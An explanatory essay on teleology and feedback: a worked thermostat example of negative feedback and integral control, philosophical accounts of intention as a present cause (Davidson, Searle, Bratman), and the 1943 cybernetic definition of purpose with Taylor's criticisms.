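# How a Future Goal Can Organise Present Behaviour: Teleology, Reference Signals and Circular Causality in Feedback Systems

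## The puzzle of the future goal, and how a feedback loop works

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the end or goal that it serves or leads to. People often explain things this way, as when they say that a woman is running to catch a train, that bees huddle for warmth, or that the heating came on to bring the room up to twenty degrees. Von Glasersfeld, in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), traces the word "teleology" to a 1728 treatise by the philosopher Christian Wolff, though people gave such explanations long before then. The end is a goal state, meaning the condition towards which the behaviour tends, and it does not yet exist when the behaviour begins. When the runner sets off, she has not caught the train and may miss it, yet catching it seems to explain why she is running.

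Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity. Engineers came to it much later, when they built machines such as thermostats, steam-engine governors and homing missiles. People are inclined to explain these machines by their goals too, but can also take them apart to see how they work. The machines run on feedback, which means that their effects return to them and alter what they do next. Much of the modern argument about goals starts from such machines, so it helps to know exactly how one works.

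### Four claims that cannot all be true

Four claims produce the difficulty, each of them plausible when taken alone.

1. Some behaviour has a correct explanation in terms of its goal.
2. An explanation in terms of a goal cites the goal state as a cause of the behaviour.
3. The goal state comes later than the behaviour, or never comes about.
4. A cause must exist, and it does not come later than its effect.

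The first two claims imply that the runner's catching the train is a cause of her running. The third implies that she catches the train after she runs, or never catches it, and the fourth implies that such an event cannot be a cause of her running. Dropping any one of the four removes the contradiction.

The second half of claim 3 poses the most serious problem. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby gives the example of a homing missile that chases a decoy and never hits its target, even though its goal was to destroy that target. Scientists can also search for a chemical element that does not exist. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025), Barandiaran and Rama still treat how future states can cause current events as an open question, and they require any teleological explanation to allow for failure.

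The debate takes its vocabulary from Aristotle, whose *Physics* distinguishes four kinds of cause. One is the end, or "that for the sake of which", which later writers call the final cause. When we say that a man is walking about to be healthy, we think we have given the cause of his walking. Aristotle probably did not have to explain how a future goal could act on the present. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, his causes are answers to the question "why?", and such an answer need not name something that acts to produce the effect. For example, front teeth regularly grow sharp and back teeth broad, which suits the animal's eating. Aristotle held that the end could account for this regularity and coincidence could not, but his explanation does not require a future meal to affect how the teeth grow now. In the seventeenth century, Spinoza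 complained that the doctrine of final causes reverses the order of nature, since it treats the effect as a cause and the cause as an effect, and puts last what by nature comes first. He argued that people know their own desires but not what produces them, so they read ends into everything else. When a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they keep asking why the wind blew and why he was passing until they take refuge in the will of God. Tugby reports a colleague's suggestion that the modern worry about backward causation probably starts with Spinoza's *Ethics*, but Tugby thinks the worry is misguided.

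Spinoza himself avoided the puzzle by denying claim 1, at least for nature at large, and held that final causes are human figments. His position is consistent but has a serious drawback, because biologists still make discoveries by asking what organs are for. Tugby mentions the thymus, whose function was an open question in the 1960s and whose study led to important work in immunology.

One could instead keep the first three claims and let causes come after their effects, though few do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), philosophers gave the idea little thought before Michael Dummett and Antony Flew argued over it in 1954. No observed phenomenon seemed to require it, and many thought it a contradiction in terms, since David Hume had defined a cause as coming before its effect. In 1956 Max Black presented what became known as the bilking argument.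 Suppose a later event A is said to cause an earlier event B. Once B has happened, someone could try to prevent A. If people can always do this successfully, B can occur without A, and A seems a poor candidate for its cause. Defenders reply that preventing A on one occasion shows only that A did not cause B on that occasion, and that events like A may still cause events like B when nobody interferes. Another reply is that perhaps, where backward causation is real, every attempt to interfere would fail.

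Neither reply helps much with goals, because people bilk goals all the time. If someone cuts off the water while a thirsty man is on his way to the tap, his walk has still happened, just as it did yesterday, when the tap ran. Anyone who says that the drink caused yesterday's walk has to explain today's differently, yet the two walks plainly have the same explanation. Backward causation also requires a future as real as the present and the past, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry explains, since the later cause has to exist at its own time. But a goal that nobody ever reaches exists at no time. Tugby makes the point with a knife, which has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cutting to be a cause. So a believer in backward causation, who has rejected only half of claim 4, has to reject the other half as well.

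That leaves claim 2, the one most people now give up. Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, called the belief that future events are agents in their own realisation "a species of superstition". Nagel still accepted goal explanations because, in his view, they describe how a system's parts compensate for changes, with the emphasis on the end result.

The general move is to find a stand-in for the goal state, something that exists before or during the behaviour and can do ordinary causal work. For the runner the obvious stand-in is her intention to catch the train, or the plan she made at breakfast. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in a 1943 paper that helped to found cybernetics, pointed to negative feedback. Other candidates are a reference signal, which is a present setting that specifies the value to reach, and a prediction of what each possible action would lead to. Barandiaran and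 Rama turn goals into constraints on an organism's present activity. Or the stand-in may lie in the past: von Glasersfeld describes a jogger who runs for the sake of his health because, in his experience, running has improved it, and what gets him out of the door is his present grasp of that connection. (One can describe most of this as giving up claim 3 instead, by letting "the goal" mean the intention or the setting, which is there already. Little hangs on the choice, so long as nobody slides from one meaning to the other halfway through an argument.)

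### A heated room

A toilet cistern works by negative feedback. After a flush, the water level drops and the float drops with it, opening a valve. Water then flows in and raises the float until the valve closes. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, credits the first documented device of this kind to Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC, who needed a constant water level to run a clock. Feedback is negative when a system's effects return to it and reduce the difference that drives it. In positive feedback, the effects increase that difference, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

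A heated room provides a numerical example. Its thermostat adjusts the heater's power in proportion to how far the room's temperature falls below the setting, whereas most household thermostats switch the heater fully on or off. Five quantities, all in degrees Celsius, describe the system.

The controlled variable, P, is the room temperature as the thermostat senses it. Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems* describes a controlled variable as one that the system keeps in a reference state and protects from disturbances, and gives the example of Romeo controlling his distance from Juliet. The disturbance, D, combines every influence on P apart from the heater, such as frost, sunshine, an open door or guests, into one figure, the temperature at which the room would settle with the heater off. The output, O, is the number of degrees the heater adds to D. The reference signal, R, also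 called the set point, is the dial setting, which specifies the value P is to have. The error signal, E, is the difference R − P.

Two equations tie these together:

P = O + D

O = k(R − P)

The first describes the room and the second describes the thermostat. The constant k is the thermostat's gain, the degrees of heating it triggers for each degree of error. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the same rule as a = K(r − p), where a is the action and p is the perception.

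P depends on O, and O depends on P. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback systems*, warn that simple causal reasoning about such a system is difficult for just this reason, and Herbert Simon's causal ordering is one method for recovering an order of causes from a set of equations. To get the numbers, though, substitution is enough. Putting the second equation into the first gives P = k(R − P) + D, and collecting the terms in P gives

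P = (kR + D)/(1 + k)

With k = 9, three situations come out as follows.

| Situation | R | D | P | E | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 10 | 19 | 1 | 9 |
| Cold day | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 | 18 |
| Ordinary day, dial turned up | 25 | 10 | 23.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

These are equilibrium values, the values at which the room settles if R and D stay constant. For example, the unheated room is at 10 degrees and someone turns the dial to 20. The error is 10, so the output is 90, meaning that the heater is running hard enough to warm the room by 90 degrees if it continued indefinitely. (A real heater would reach its maximum long before.) But the output falls as the room warms. At 15 degrees, the error is 5 and the output is 45. At 18, the output is 18, which together with D would support a room at 28, so the temperature keeps rising. At 19, the output is 9, and 9 + 10 is 19, so the heater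 supplies exactly enough heat to hold the room there. If a visitor's body heat raises the temperature to 19.5, the output drops to 4.5 and the room drifts back down.

The room settles at 19 degrees, although the dial reads 20, because this heater runs only when there is an error. At exactly 20 the error would be zero, the heater would be off, and the room would start cooling towards 10. In *Control basics I*, Lanari finds the same thing for a mass that a spring-like force pulls towards a desired position. The mass approaches the position without reaching it, and a stronger spring brings it closer. As long as D stays at 10, the room never reaches 20 degrees, so the goal state never comes about, yet "to bring the room up to twenty" is still a good explanation of why the heater is running. The dial setting, the sensed temperature and the difference between them do exist.

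Between the first and second rows of the table, D falls by ten degrees but P falls by only one, because the output doubles from 9 to 18 and makes up the other nine. Between the first and third rows, R rises by five and P rises by 4.5. In general, the formula shows that P changes by 1/(1 + k) of any change in D and by k/(1 + k) of any change in R. With k = 9, these fractions are one tenth and nine tenths, so the same loop keeps the room temperature nearly steady when the weather changes and moves it most of the way to a new dial setting.

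The gain determines how strongly the system resists change. If P goes up by one degree, E goes down by one and O goes down by nine. The loop gain, which is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a change, is therefore −9, and the minus sign is what makes the feedback negative. Raising k to 99 would bring the ordinary room to 19.9. But k can't be raised indefinitely if sensors and heaters lag, because a strong correction then arrives late and overshoots. The two equations leave out this delay and describe only where the room settles. *Control Theory Tutorial* gives a worked example in which the system becomes unstable as soon as k passes 8.

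### The same room with a timer

An open loop does not use the results of its output to correct that output. Suppose the heater runs on a timer that adds ten degrees whatever the thermometer reads. On the ordinary day, with D at 10, the room reaches exactly 20, one degree closer to the target than with the thermostat. On the cold day, with D at 0, the room reaches only 10, compared with 18 under the thermostat. On a mild day, with D at 15, it reaches 25, compared with 19.5 under the thermostat. With the timer, any change in D changes the room temperature by the same amount.

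So feedback is useful when things vary in ways nobody has foreseen. An open-loop system cannot use information about the error, as *Control Theory Tutorial* explains, so its designer has to rely on knowing the process and its likely inputs. A householder with a perfect weather forecast and an exact figure for the heater's power could do very well with a timer, but she would have to redo the calculations each time she wanted a different temperature, since nothing in the timer corresponds to R.

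The heater can also vary. If it ages until it delivers a third less heat, the timer adds 6.7 degrees instead of ten, and the ordinary room drops from 20 to 16.7 degrees. In the thermostat's loop, the same wear lowers k from 9 to 6, but the room drops only from 19 to about 18.6 degrees. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used this effect in 1927 for telephone amplifiers that had to lie on the sea bed for perhaps twenty years while their vacuum tubes wore out. Cziko relates that Black built in far more amplification than the job required, then gave up most of it through negative feedback, which left the amplifiers almost unaffected by changes in the tubes.

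### Getting rid of the last degree

A small change to the thermostat removes the leftover error. Let the error set the rate at which the output changes, where before it set the output itself:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

The heater's power keeps rising while the room is below 20 and keeps falling while the room is above 20, so it holds steady only when P equals R. Engineers call this integral control. At equilibrium the error is zero, and since P = O + D still holds, O must equal R − D. O is therefore 10 on the ordinary day, 20 on the cold day, and 15 on the ordinary day with the dial at 25. The gain no longer affects the final output, only how quickly the system reaches it.

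To see how fast the error shrinks, suppose a room is so small that its temperature follows O + D at once, and k is 9 per hour. A cold front lowers D from 10 to 0, and the room falls from 20 to 10 degrees. If D then stays at 0, the error after t hours is 10e^(−9t), which is about one degree after a quarter of an hour and about a tenth of a degree after half an hour. If the weather instead keeps cooling by a degree every hour, the error settles at a ninth of a degree.

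Once the room has recovered from the cold front, the error is zero, but the heater is running at 20, twice its power before the front. In this version, the heater's power depends on the error accumulated over time rather than only on the current error. The ten extra degrees of output are nine times the error added up over the whole recovery, and they remain when the error reaches zero.

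## Intentions and plans as present causes

The runner has not yet caught her train, but she already wants to catch it and believes that running will get her there in time. Most philosophers of action explain her running by states like these. The content of a want or belief, meaning what it is about, can concern next week even though the state exists today. The future therefore enters the explanation only as something the agent's present state represents.

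In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1925), the philosopher C. J. Ducasse held that to explain a fact is to propose another fact that would have been sufficient for it under a known law. Ripe apples fall when somebody shakes the tree, so a shaken tree explains a fallen apple. But the laws that tempt people to talk of purposes often state necessary conditions instead, such as "only if the soil is moist will the plant live". The plant's survival next month depends on moisture today but does not suffice to produce it, and Ducasse asks how a fact that has not yet occurred could cause one that has. With a gardener, the cause can come first, because she waters the plant out of a present desire for it to live and a present belief that it needs water. That belief would explain her watering just as well if it were false.

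On this account, an act is purposive when the agent believes it will have a certain result, desires that result, and acts because of the belief and desire together. The runner meets all these conditions before the train leaves. "She ran to catch the train" is true even if she misses it, because "to catch the train" describes what she wants, not an event. The account therefore rejects the second of the four claims that produced the puzzle, that an explanation in terms of a goal cites the goal state as a cause.

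Ducasse applied his definition strictly. He counted a prospector digging for gold as acting purposively, but not a squirrel storing nuts, because nobody would say that the squirrel believes it will otherwise starve next winter, or that it now wants not to starve then. He allowed that belief and desire might be nothing more than neurons. If they are mechanisms of a particular kind, acts that come from those mechanisms are purposive, so an act can have both a mechanical and a teleological explanation.

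The causal condition needs an argument, because people usually have more reasons than they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. Larry may also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, even though he went for the haircut. Donald Davidson, whose *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) collects the papers that made the causal view standard, argued in 1963 that the difference is causal, since Larry's desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for a soda did not. Some philosophers instead treat explanation by purposes as basic and non-causal. They can point out that Larry would have gone without the prospect of a soda but not without the prospect of a haircut. That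 identifies the right reason, but it doesn't explain why those statements about Larry are true, which is much of what anyone puzzled by future goals wants to know.

### Looking for what is not there

The best argument for the intention answer comes from goals that do not exist. Richard Taylor made it in 1950, and Israel Scheffler in 1959. People search for things that do not exist as purposefully as they do anything else. Suppose two men are searching for their keys. One man's keys are in the last drawer he will check, and the other's were burned with the rubbish this morning. Until the last drawer, the two may do exactly the same things, each in order to find his keys. The second man's keys cannot be what moves him, because they no longer exist. If the two searches have the same kind of explanation, the first man's keys are not what moves him either. Both men are, however, in a present state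 that represents their keys.

A goal is missing throughout its pursuit, even when the pursuit succeeds. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, considers a woman halfway across a street. She is crossing it, but if a bus hits her before she reaches the other side, there will never have been a crossing. If she does reach the other side, her crossing exists as a finished act only then, when it is too late to intend it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, makes a related point about starting a car. "I intend to start my car" can be true even if the car never starts, so the sentence does not relate the speaker to a particular starting of the car.

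A person may even act towards a goal that has become impossible. *Intention* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn. He can no longer take the shortest route, and it is hard to explain how his steps are directed at that outcome without mentioning his intention.

This rules out the goal object as a cause, but it does not show that an intention must take its place. When a homing missile chases a decoy, its target is also missing, yet few people would say the missile has intentions. The cause could be any present state that can be the same in success and in failure, or a history of past results, like that of the jogger whose earlier runs improved his health.

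### Before the act and during it

A want and a belief are not quite enough, even for people, as Davidson himself came to think. Someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never start building it, and this "pure intending" is hard to fit into an account that starts from acts and the wants behind them. The opposite case is also difficult. A man thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and paces the room. He paces intentionally, but he formed no intention to pace beforehand.

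The pacing man is John Searle's example. In *Intention and action* (1983), Searle argues that an intention succeeds only if it helps to bring about the act it represents, and he makes this causal condition part of the intention's content. Performing the act isn't enough, because a man who intends to skip breakfast may skip it only because he forgot about it. Searle also distinguishes a prior intention, formed before the act, from an intention in action, which is present during the act. Every action has an intention in action, but only some have a prior intention.

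*The content of intentions* (Pacherie, 2000) distinguishes the prior intention to raise an arm from the intention in action involved in raising it. The prior intention represents the whole action, and it succeeds if it causes an intention in action that in turn makes the arm go up. The intention in action represents only the movement, but in much more detail, including its speed and path. It also guides and monitors the movement until it is complete, rather than only triggering it.

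Two old observations suggest that an intention to move is distinct from the movement. William James described a patient with an anaesthetised arm who closed his eyes and tried to raise it while someone held it down without his knowledge. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised that the arm had not moved. Wilder Penfield produced the reverse by applying an electrode to the motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives voluntary movement. His patients felt the arm move but reported no experience of moving it.

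McDowell finds Searle's account of intention too complicated. Suppose a woman on the kerb intends to cross when the light turns green. Searle holds that the green light leads her prior intention to generate new intentions, aimed at the movements of her legs. McDowell thinks she has one intention throughout, aimed at crossing the street, which becomes an intention in action when its time comes. He adds that she has to keep track of how far she has got, since otherwise she could not intend to go on from there to the other side. On both accounts, intention must keep working after she steps off the kerb for her to get across.

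### Plans that settle later choices

Much of an intention's effect on behaviour comes well before the intended act. Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, mostly partial ones that people fill in as they go. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he illustrates the theory with his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Because of this intention, he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Together with his other intentions, it also rules out some of the options. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider it. That leaves a cab or a bus, which he compares for speed, convenience and cost. He settles on a cab at six, and if nothing intervenes, he will go to look for one when he notices that it is six.

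A man can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even if he knows he cannot do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend to do both while knowing this. Bratman explains the difference by arguing that plans serve purposes that wants do not. People have little time to deliberate when the moment for action comes, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. A plan that could not be carried out would not help with either.

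Plans also have to resist revision. Suppose Bratman has decided on the theatre and learns on the way there that a string quartet is playing nearby. If he reconsidered, he might prefer the quartet. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, and the gain may not be enough to justify this. It can then be reasonable for him to carry on to the theatre, even though he would reasonably have changed his mind had he reconsidered. This is what Bratman means by commitment. The decision he made on Friday affects what he does on Saturday partly by keeping him from reconsidering.

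A goal can also guide an act without being the content of an intention. In an example from *Two Faces of Intention*, someone plays two difficult video games at once, guiding a "missile" towards a target with each hand. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. Trying for both is still sensible, since it raises the chance of hitting one. The player hits the first target through skill, and so hits it intentionally. But if that required an intention to hit it, the player would also need an intention to hit the second target, and would knowingly intend two incompatible things. Bratman concludes that the player intended something, but not to hit the first target. Yet the player was steering in order to hit it, watching the screen and correcting the missile's course by hand.

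### The climber who lets go

An intention can cause the right result in the wrong way, so being caused by an intention is not enough to make an act intentional. Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The want and the belief horrify him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips. They caused the very movement that would give him what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

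Some deviant chains go wrong outside the body. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. One could deal with this case by requiring events to follow the route the killer had in mind, from trigger to bullet to victim, much as David Armstrong proposed. The climber's case is harder, because his chain goes wrong between the want and the hand. Adding a want to loosen his grip does not help, since that want could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action, though he still thought that they do cause it.

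Searle's distinction gives part of a reply. No intention in action came between the climber's want and the opening of his fingers, so he performed no action. Pacherie notes that this still leaves the right connection between a prior intention and the intention in action unexplained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith instead require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. If the rope were stickier, a climber who meant to drop it would open his hand differently, but the frightened climber's hand would move as before. Harry Frankfurt holds that guidance during a movement, not what came before it, makes it an action. Kieran Setiya requires the agent's desire both to cause the movement and to go on guiding it.

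They seem right about the climber, but sensitivity cannot be the whole difference. A climber on a hot day sweats more as his temperature rises and less as it falls, but he does not sweat intentionally. The corrections also have to move the act towards what the agent intends. Some intentional acts are too quick for much correction. A person can decide today to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, and the blink will be over before feedback could change it. So feedback helps to explain how intentions guide acts that take time, but it does not supply the definition that Davidson despaired of giving.

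### Ten identical commands

Most acts that people explain by goals, such as walking to a station, take time. Nikolai Bernstein, a Soviet physiologist, argued that an intention cannot fully determine such an act before it starts. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, dates the argument to 1935. When someone opens a door, the movement depends on the nerve signals to the arm, but also on the stiffness of the handle, the weight of the door, the oil in the hinge and the wind outside. These other factors vary, and nobody can foresee them all.

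The same signals therefore produce different movements on different occasions, and repeating a movement requires different signals. Bernstein gave the example of a trained runner, whose strides are nearly identical because the senses keep correcting them. If the runner's muscles received ten identical impulses in a row, he wrote, the best one could hope for would be "10 ugly steps, each one different from the others". The ten impulses are a thought experiment, but the same reasoning applies to the heated room. On the ordinary day, the thermostat held the heater's output at 9 degrees, which brought the room to 19. Replaying that output on the cold day would leave the room at 9, whereas the working thermostat held it at 18.

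Errors also add up over a sequence. According to Yin, replaying a recording of the nerve signals from one walk home would not take the walker home again. A heading two degrees off puts the walker about 35 metres to one side after a kilometre. Someone with open eyes would correct the heading without noticing.

Many researchers on movement hold that the brain predicts disturbances and computes commands to match. Yin objects that the brain would need the mass of each segment of the arm, the properties of its muscles, the changing leverage at each joint and a good deal of physics, all in real time. This is a fair objection to relying on prediction alone, but it does not show that brains never predict. Bernstein's argument does not depend on that claim, because he is arguing against a fixed list of commands. A plan for getting home has to specify results, such as being at the corner and then at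 the door, and let the commands depend on what happens on the way.

### A description of the goal is not enough

A specification of a result does nothing by itself. If someone wrote "20 degrees" on a card and pinned it to the wall of a cold room, the room would stay cold. Even in a working thermostat, the setting is not enough to predict what the heater will do because, as Yin points out, it contains no information about how the system should behave. With the dial at 25, the heater runs if the room is at 10 and stays off if the room is at 30.

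The same holds for people. Two commuters intend to be on the platform by a quarter past eight. One is running, while the other arrived early and is sitting on a bench. They intend the same thing but act differently because they are at different distances from the goal. If we explain the running only by the intention, we are assuming that the runner is not there yet and knows it.

A comparison with a goal can drive action even in a machine that has no intentions. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, the device stores a signal representing that speed and then adjusts the fuel to maintain it, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating. Cziko argues that the difference between the stored goal and current conditions drives the correction, without any effect from a future state.

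Ducasse would have refused to call the cruise control purposive. He discussed a water tank with a float, and argued that people call the restored level an "end", and not simply an effect, because they take an interest in it. He has a point, since nobody would have built the tank without that interest. But the signal for 65 is part of the cruise control, and changing it changes the speed at which the car settles, whether or not any onlooker cares. If we keep the word "purposive" for creatures with beliefs and desires, as Ducasse did, we need some other account of a large class of goal explanations, including those of thermostats and missiles. It seems better to say that an intention is one kind of present stand-in for a goal, and that a machine's setting is another.

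### The hammer and the nail

In 1960 the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram combined the two ideas in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. Their building block was the test-operate-test-exit unit, or TOTE. Psych Web's *Negative Feedback* explains it with their example of hammering a nail. The carpenter tests whether the nail is sticking up. If it is, she operates by hitting it, then tests again. She repeats this until the nail no longer sticks up, then exits, perhaps moving on to the next nail.

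The plan does not specify the number of blows. If a nail stands 30 millimetres out of the wood, the carpenter strikes three times in soft pine, where each blow drives it 10 millimetres, and six times in hard oak, where each blow drives it 5. A carpenter told to "hit it three times" would do as well in pine, but in oak she would leave 15 millimetres sticking out. Bernstein made the same point about nerve signals. Each "operate" step can contain smaller units, for lifting the hammer and for bringing it down, much as one control system can set the reference signal of another.

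Unlike a thermostat, which keeps correcting for as long as it has power, a TOTE unit has an exit and stops once its test is passed. A carpenter who has moved on to the next nail will not notice if the first works loose. The exit makes the unit suitable for tasks that come to an end, and for plans in which one task follows another. But a nail that has hit a steel plate will never pass the test, and a carpenter who had only this unit would hammer forever. She also needs some way to give up, which the loop alone does not provide. Bratman's account of when people reconsider their plans addresses this problem.

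Much of the explanation in terms of intentions therefore holds, except for the idea that an intention is a single push before the act. The condition in the test, that the nail be flush with the wood, is a goal in the sense that Taylor and Scheffler needed. It is present from the first blow, concerns a state that may never come about, and affects every blow that follows. The larger plan specifies which nails to drive and in what order, and those questions stay settled during the hammering.

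The man whose keys went into the furnace fits the same scheme. He tests whether the keys are in the coat, finds they are not, and moves on to the drawer. Each failed test leads him to the next place, and he stops when a test succeeds or he gives up. The keys don't have to exist for any of this to happen, but he does have to be able to tell that a bottle opener he pulls out of the drawer is not his keys.

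## Purpose defined as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that used tracking data to predict where an aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback that narrows the gap between a present state and an intended one. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the two men extended this idea to animals and people. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the three called behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it. Their definition does not mention beliefs or desires, so it includes the missiles and thermostats that Ducasse's definition excluded.

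### Clocks, torpedoes and snakes

The three authors described objects from the outside, leaving out their inner workings. They defined an object's output as any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input as any outside event that alters it. Behaviour was any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they subdivided behaviour.

They first divided behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output, which it may have stored earlier. A thrown stone behaves passively because its energy comes from the throw. So does a soaring bird, because it only controls energy that stays in the air around it.

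"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it has feedback, meaning that signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is going on. Feedback behaviour may also involve prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because a scent carries information about distance but not about time.

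Clocks and guns are designed for a purpose, but their behaviour is not purposeful. A clock moves in an orderly way but towards no particular final condition. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random, and a roulette wheel is useful precisely because it has no goal. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does behave purposefully, since it turns when its target ship turns. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" called this purpose intrinsic and noted that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

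The snake is a harder case because its strike at a frog is too fast for signals to pass from its eyes to its brain and muscles in time to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Yet they wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. The two statements are compatible if the snake uses such signals to aim before it strikes. But Rosenblueth and colleagues grouped the snake with a machine that someone has set to hit a lamp, although the machine is insensitive to light and so receives no signals from the lamp. Whoever set the machine did the aiming, as with a gun, so by the researchers' own reasoning about guns its behaviour should not be purposeful. Their definition works best for behaviour that lasts long enough to be corrected while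 it is under way.

### A glass of water

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defends the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that result, and the movements follow without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. Bernstein had reached a similar conclusion from runners' strides. The paper suggests that experimenters who stimulate the motor cortex cannot reproduce a voluntary act because the electrode activates the output pathways without activating a purpose. This argument treats purpose as a physiological fact about the person, so it fits badly with a method that ignores internal structure.

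Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose a machine is chasing a moving light and swings 10 centimetres too far to the left. The light then falls on it more strongly from the right, so it turns back, but overshoots by 15 centimetres. The next swing takes it 22.5 centimetres too far to the left, and before long it misses the light. If each swing were half as large as the one before, the errors would be 10, 5 and 2.5 centimetres, and the machine would soon be on course. Engineers call this reduction damping.

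Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared the undamped machine to a patient with a diseased cerebellum. At rest the patient shows no obvious disorder, but when he carries a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A resemblance between two oscillations cannot establish this, since other faults might also make a hand shake. But the comparison draws attention to how movements are corrected, which an explanation by intentions leaves out. The patient wants to drink and knows where his mouth is, so the trouble seems to lie in the corrections rather than in his intention.

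### Leaving causes out

Near its end, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims that purposefulness, as defined in the paper, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". The authors thought teleology had been discredited because people took it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect, and scientists who rejected such causes rejected purpose too. They wanted to restore purpose as a scientific concept, but left causality outside the scope of their essay. They added that teleology in their sense is compatible with determinism, since a target-seeking torpedo may be as deterministic as a clock.

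Defining purpose as negative feedback avoids the puzzle of the future goal because it does not claim that the goal state causes anything. But it does not explain what does cause the behaviour. The definition avoids backward causation, but it isn't really independent of causality, because saying that the error controls the torpedo's course is a causal claim. If the rudder moved at random and happened to match the error all the way to the ship, the torpedo would not be a servomechanism.

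The meaning of "goal" also changes during the paper. In the definition, the goal is a final condition, such as the torpedo's reaching the ship. But in the phrase "signals from the goal", the goal must be the ship itself, because a collision that has not happened yet makes no sound. The change matters little for a torpedo, because the ship exists. In a cold room, however, no object corresponds to the goal of twenty degrees, so nothing can send signals from it. The thermometer responds to the present temperature, so something in the thermostat must represent twenty degrees. *The Things We Do* makes a similar criticism of 1940s cybernetics, which left unclear how such systems represent a purpose and where the purpose comes from. The index to Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* lists "purpose" only as part of "purpose tremor", a disorder.

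### Taylor and the car

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined the definitions one by one. He noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. He is right, but the objection does little to weaken the classification. A boulder in a stream supplies no energy to the water, so the next step classes it as passive and does not consider whether it has a purpose.

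Taylor's remark about "correlation" matters more. The authors used the word once and never defined it. Taylor observed that, in the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. By that definition, almost any process that ends has a goal. A burning candle supplies its own energy, and its flame finally reaches the candlestick, which is a definite relation in space to another object, yet nobody thinks the flame was trying to get there. The authors could reply that no signal from the candlestick alters the burning. That is a good reply, but it means that feedback alone distinguishes purposeful behaviour from other processes, and that the talk of final conditions adds very little to the definition.

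Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same volume of the journal. They asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. The car may have a driver, or it may have mechanical sense organs and controls. They argued that an observer would analyse its behaviour the same way in both cases. They concluded that if purpose is to be a scientific concept, people must be able to recognise it from the act, without looking into the nature of whatever performs it.

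In his rejoinder, Taylor conceded that he had not explained what he meant by purpose. He now explained it in terms of desire and belief, in an account close to Ducasse's, but allowed the belief to be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, and he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

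Each side is partly right about the car. A driver who only wanted to frighten the man would follow him just as closely until the last few metres, so an observer cannot tell the purpose before then, although the driver knows it all along. The observer could learn more by replacing the man with a dummy and seeing whether the car brakes, or by pulling the dummy sideways on a rope. If the car turns after it every time, then its steering corrects the distance to the dummy, whether or not any person takes an interest. That answers Taylor's doubt about inanimate goals, at least for machines that one can test this way.

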